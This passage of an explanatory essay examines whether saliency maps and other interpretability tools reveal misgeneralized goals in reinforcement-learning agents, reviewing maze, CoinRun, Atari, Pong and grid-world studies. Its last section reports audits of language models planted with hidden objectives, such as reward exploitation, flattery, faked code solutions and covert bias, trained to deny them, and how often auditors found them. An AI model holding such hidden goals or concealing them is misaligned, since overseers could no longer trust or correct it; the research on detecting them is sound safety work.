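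The commenter's distinction matters for attribution maps whichever terms one prefers, because a channel that tracks the cheese could feed a computation that makes the agent approach the cheese, avoid it or ignore it. The resampling test shows that this maze agent's moves depend on the tracked position. In CoinRun, researchers have found a feature that responds to coins but have not published an equivalent test of its effect on the agent's moves.

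### From the late layers to the moves

A study posted on the Alignment Forum in July 2023 traced the same maze agent's error closer to its output. Its author compared channel activity in two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. The clearest difference was in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer. When the cheese was in its training region, high activity in this channel meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up.

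When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity still sent the mouse up about 95% of the time, but up usually led to the corner and not to the cheese. So the later layers still used the signal the same way, but it no longer indicated the direction of the cheese. Other channels behaved similarly for other directions.

In the training mazes, the cheese was always near the corner. Someone who saw only those mazes would have had good reason to label channel 121 "the cheese is up", but "the corner is up" would have fitted nearly as well. The coin and the wall posed the same difficulty, and here it arises in a channel that directly affects the agent's moves.

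The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up. But the author chose mazes where going up would seldom help, so the improvement does not mean that zeroing the channel repairs the network. The study also does not explain why the channel responds to the route to the corner.

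Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made saliency maps for the moves of a maze agent from the 2022 project, which nobody had reported doing for the CoinRun agents. They found the preference they expected, for the top-right corner. With no cheese in the maze, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. In another maze, where it could go up or left, it went left with 96% probability because that led towards its goal, so it was not simply favouring "up". They read these preferences from the action probabilities in mazes they had designed for the purpose, so the saliency maps helped to illustrate the preference but weren't needed to detect it.

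In one maze, the cheese was in the bottom left, but the saliency map highlighted a broad area at the top right and gave the cheese only slight importance. The agent's most likely move was to the right, with a probability of 69%. That map would have been a useful warning, and it shows that a positional goal can be visible in a saliency map when the goal depends on the maze's layout.

Another map would have been misleading. The mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right edge, and Trim and Grayston report high saliency near the cheese even though the mouse moved in the opposite direction. (They later describe the cheese's saliency as minimal, so it is unclear how high it was.) High saliency near the cheese need not mean that the mouse will approach it. In the invented example above, something that lowers the preference for "right" by 2 points gets a lot of credit, but an agent with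 a constant preference of 3 still goes right.

Trim and Grayston wondered whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the agent visits before going on to the cheese. They tested this by starting the agent in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left. The agent moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%.

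## Tests on other systems with a known flaw

One game can't show whether saliency maps generally miss a wrong goal. Researchers have also tested the maps on other agents, either planting a flaw or changing the game to check for one they suspected. The maps did well when the agent relied on something no good player would look at, but worse when it relied on something a good player would also watch. CoinRun is closer to the harder cases, since an agent pursuing the coin would also have reason to notice the end of the level.

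### Planted hints

The best result for saliency maps dates from 2018. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari video games. For one group of agents, the brightness of these pixels showed which move a strong expert agent was most likely to make, while for a control group it was random. Both groups learned by imitating the expert, so the first group could read the expert's likely move from the hint pixels, but the control agents had to look at the game.

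After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. They then made saliency maps by blurring a small patch of the frame and measuring how much the policy's scores for the moves changed:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the same frame blurred around the point $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores. A constant preference for one move cancels in the subtraction, so this method misses it, as the gradient methods do. However, the researchers' separate maps for the policy and the value estimate generally highlighted very different regions.

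In all three games, the maps clearly distinguished the agents that used the hints from those that didn't. Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 chose the hint-using agent. With maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the hint-using agent. Five couldn't tell either time. After seeing the maps, 21 of the 31 correctly identified the hint pixels as what the hint-using agent mainly relied on.

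The students all watched the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the agents a second time. Even with the maps, 13 of them did not pick the right agent.

This test was also easy, because the hint pixels were in a fixed place away from the ball, paddle and bricks, and a good Breakout player has no use for them. A viewer only had to notice that the map was bright there. In CoinRun, by contrast, people hope to see a bright coin, so they may not take it as a sign of a flaw.

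Saliency maps also helped researchers diagnose some agents that had failed to learn a game well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that several partly trained agents were not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that it did not penalize the agent for being caught by a ghost. In that case, though, they already knew from the poor scores that something was wrong.

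### Claims tested by changing the game

Most researchers who explained an agent's behaviour with saliency maps did not check the explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of them. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. For one, that support was more saliency maps from additional runs of the game. For the other two, researchers had changed what the agent saw.

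Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind themselves. They used versions of Atari games that let them edit the game's state, such as an enemy's position, and redraw the screen to match. Blurring or masking pixels, by contrast, creates images the game would never produce.

Their first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An agent's saliency maps were bright around a gap in the bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such gaps. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the maps became dimmer at the gap if it moved left and brighter if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the gap's position, much as the credit given to the coin in the 2020 CoinRun network seemed to depend on the coin's position.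 But the researchers measured the maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so the test is better evidence about the maps than about the agent's aim.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, although a player doesn't need to read it. The researchers tried freezing the score, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every so often and replacing it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, typically because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score stayed nearly the same. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.274.

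This result partly supports the maps. They marked the score, an irrelevant part of the screen, and the agent did depend on it. But they could not show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would do the most harm.

In the third test, enemies in Amidar appeared to grow brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames gave this little support. One of the five enemies did tend to be brighter when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness, but the five showed no consistent pattern. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them.

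A later study of Pong gives an even closer parallel to the coin and the wall. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. A straight-line rule could therefore predict 99.2% of the variation in the ball's height (the square of the correlation) from the paddle alone. As a result, training does little to make an agent rely on the ball rather than the opponent's paddle.

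Importance maps of ordinary deep-learning agents marked the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but they did not show that the agents were using it to work out where the ball was. A viewer would probably assume that the agents were watching their opponent in order to beat it.

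A screen with a missing paddle is also unfamiliar to the agent, which could explain some of the drop. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made another version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They count the results on both versions as evidence against relying on the maps.

The paper describes the Pong failure as goal misalignment and compares it to CoinRun. But the agent could no longer play once the paddle was hidden, so this test mainly shows a loss of skill. It is still good evidence about the maps, because they looked reassuring even though the agent depended on the wrong object.

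### Attention measured over training

More recent work has tried to make saliency maps less dependent on a viewer's impression. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency on each object in a game and followed the totals through training. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a network's output and passes credit back one layer at a time while keeping the total the same. The attention on an object $o$ is

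$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R^{(k)}_o(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 frames and $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the credit. $R_k$ is the credit for unit $k$, and $R^{(k)}_o$ is the part of that unit's credit that falls on the object's pixels. Since the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in $h$ must come from the network.

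In Breakout, this measure corresponded well to how much reward agents lost when the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that estimate the value of each move, had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO and A2C, another actor-critic algorithm. After the colour change, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward and the others lost almost none. Changing the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. This evidence is stronger than that for most claims in the 2019 survey, because the researchers compared attention with behaviour across ten agents for each algorithm.

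Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. A saliency-based measurement showed that agents kept paying some attention to the useless ball. When they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the useless one, confirming the unintended behaviour that the measurement had suggested.

Their third example is the most like CoinRun. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The buttons were always in the same places, and the agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. Agents trained with buttons in varying positions paid significantly more attention to the buttons. An agent that hardly looks at the buttons has probably memorised where they are, just as one that ignored the coin on ordinary CoinRun levels would probably not seek it elsewhere. But this example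 only compared two kinds of training and did not test the agents trained with fixed buttons on moved ones.

The method would have two weaknesses on CoinRun. Someone has to list the objects in advance, and "right" is a direction, not an object. In actor-critic agents, the measurement also goes through a layer that the policy and value function share, so it might not distinguish a policy that moves right from a value function that responds to the wall.

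### Other ways to find a wrong goal early

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut by building a different kind of agent, one whose decisions people can read. These agents first turn the screen into named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then choose a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers had not known about this problem, and after seeing it in the tree, they tested ordinary agents too, with the opponent's paddle hidden. When they removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained it, it played just as well in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden.

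This comes closer than any of the CoinRun studies to finding a flaw by inspection and then confirming it by experiment, but it depended on a program that could identify the objects on the screen.

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, used a decision tree to examine an agent that had to reach a goal square in a small grid world while avoiding lava. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this level consistently, but its tree contained little more than rules for following the wall and not stepping into lava. None of the rules would lead the agent to a goal placed somewhere else. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Retraining with varied positions fixed the problem.

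A tree can also show a preference that nothing on the screen causes, which a saliency map leaves out. If a CoinRun agent always preferred to move right, most branches of its tree would end in "right". The tree in this method is the policy itself, and a separate neural network, the critic, estimates value during training, so nobody could mistake the critic's proxy for the actor's.

A common alternative is to train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may not match the network. Marton compared the reward of the trained policy with that of the tree people would read. The gap averaged 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations for trees fitted afterwards, depending on tree size, and was close to zero for trees trained directly. The Pong study used fitted trees, which is one reason it needed the test with the hidden paddle.

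The grid-world example is much easier than CoinRun. The tree's inputs were the types of object in the nine squares around the agent, and such trees do poorly with raw images. The environment was also designed to test for misgeneralization, so a reader had good reason to look for it. As in Pong, the agent that got stuck had lost its skill and was not competently pursuing another goal.

It may also be possible to predict an agent's goal without looking inside it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with more than 100 training pipelines, each of which taught an agent to find one or two kinds of object in a maze, such as a red cross. Training only on red crosses doesn't determine whether the agent should value redness, the cross shape or both, the same ambiguity as with the coin and the wall. Brown and Young then tested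 every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. That figure measures the consistency of the preferences, not how well anyone could predict them from training. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal.

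To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young modelled an agent's values with ten numbers and simulated how training would change them. In the simplest case, with one stage of training and values that start at zero, the model gives an object with features $\phi'$ the value

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}$$

after training on an object with features $\phi$. The constant $\tau$ sets how firmly the agent pursues its goal, and the matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $S$ is diagonal, with 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red". After training on red crosses, a black cross gets $4/(4+1)$, or 80%, of the value of a red cross, and a red ring gets 20%. So the model estimates how the agent will divide value between features that always appear together in training,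 which a saliency map may not reveal.

The model predicted preferences better than several simpler versions of itself. After the researchers fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also worked for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model may not yet fully capture the effects of order. To estimate $S$, the researchers also had to observe many similar agents on new pairs of objects. Using this approach for CoinRun would first require testing some agents on levels with moved coins, and one such test would be enough to expose the goal misgeneralization.

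### Hidden behaviours in language models

Audits of language models can avoid the hindsight of the CoinRun studies, because one group can plant a flaw and another can look for it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its training reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

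People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of a language model, such as flattering users, faking solutions to programming problems or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, and then trained the models not to confess. The auditor could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

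With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best additional tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI system to write many varied prompts, such as text for the model to continue or the opening words of a reply, and did not look inside the model.

Interpretability tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, helped less. For models with the weaker protection against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models were trained on documents, but made almost no difference when the models were trained on conversations. For models with the stronger protection, they lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

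They still helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. It succeeded in 8 runs with a tool that breaks the model's activity into recognisable features, and in 14 with one that describes the activity in ordinary language. With two of the prompt-writing tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

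*AuditBench* did not test how much an auditor would learn from reading the training data, but some of its best tools may recover part of that information. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, an AI company. None of the interpretability tools helped the auditor find this. Another tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, and the users they wrote said they worked at Anthropic, as in the training examples. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The equivalent clue in CoinRun would be that every training level has its coin at the far right.

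The auditor also failed in some cases where it had useful evidence. When it examined a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the feature tool pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The blank left half of the 2020 coin-feature picture was a similar clue, useful only to someone who thought to ask about coins in other places. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers expect more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

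These audits differ from the CoinRun case in several ways. The auditor knew there was something to find and could try any prompt, which is closer to moving the coin than to studying recordings of ordinary levels. The researchers had trained the behaviours in directly, and they note that this may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops on its own. None of the interpretability tools was a saliency map, so we can infer little from the results about how well an auditor would do with one.
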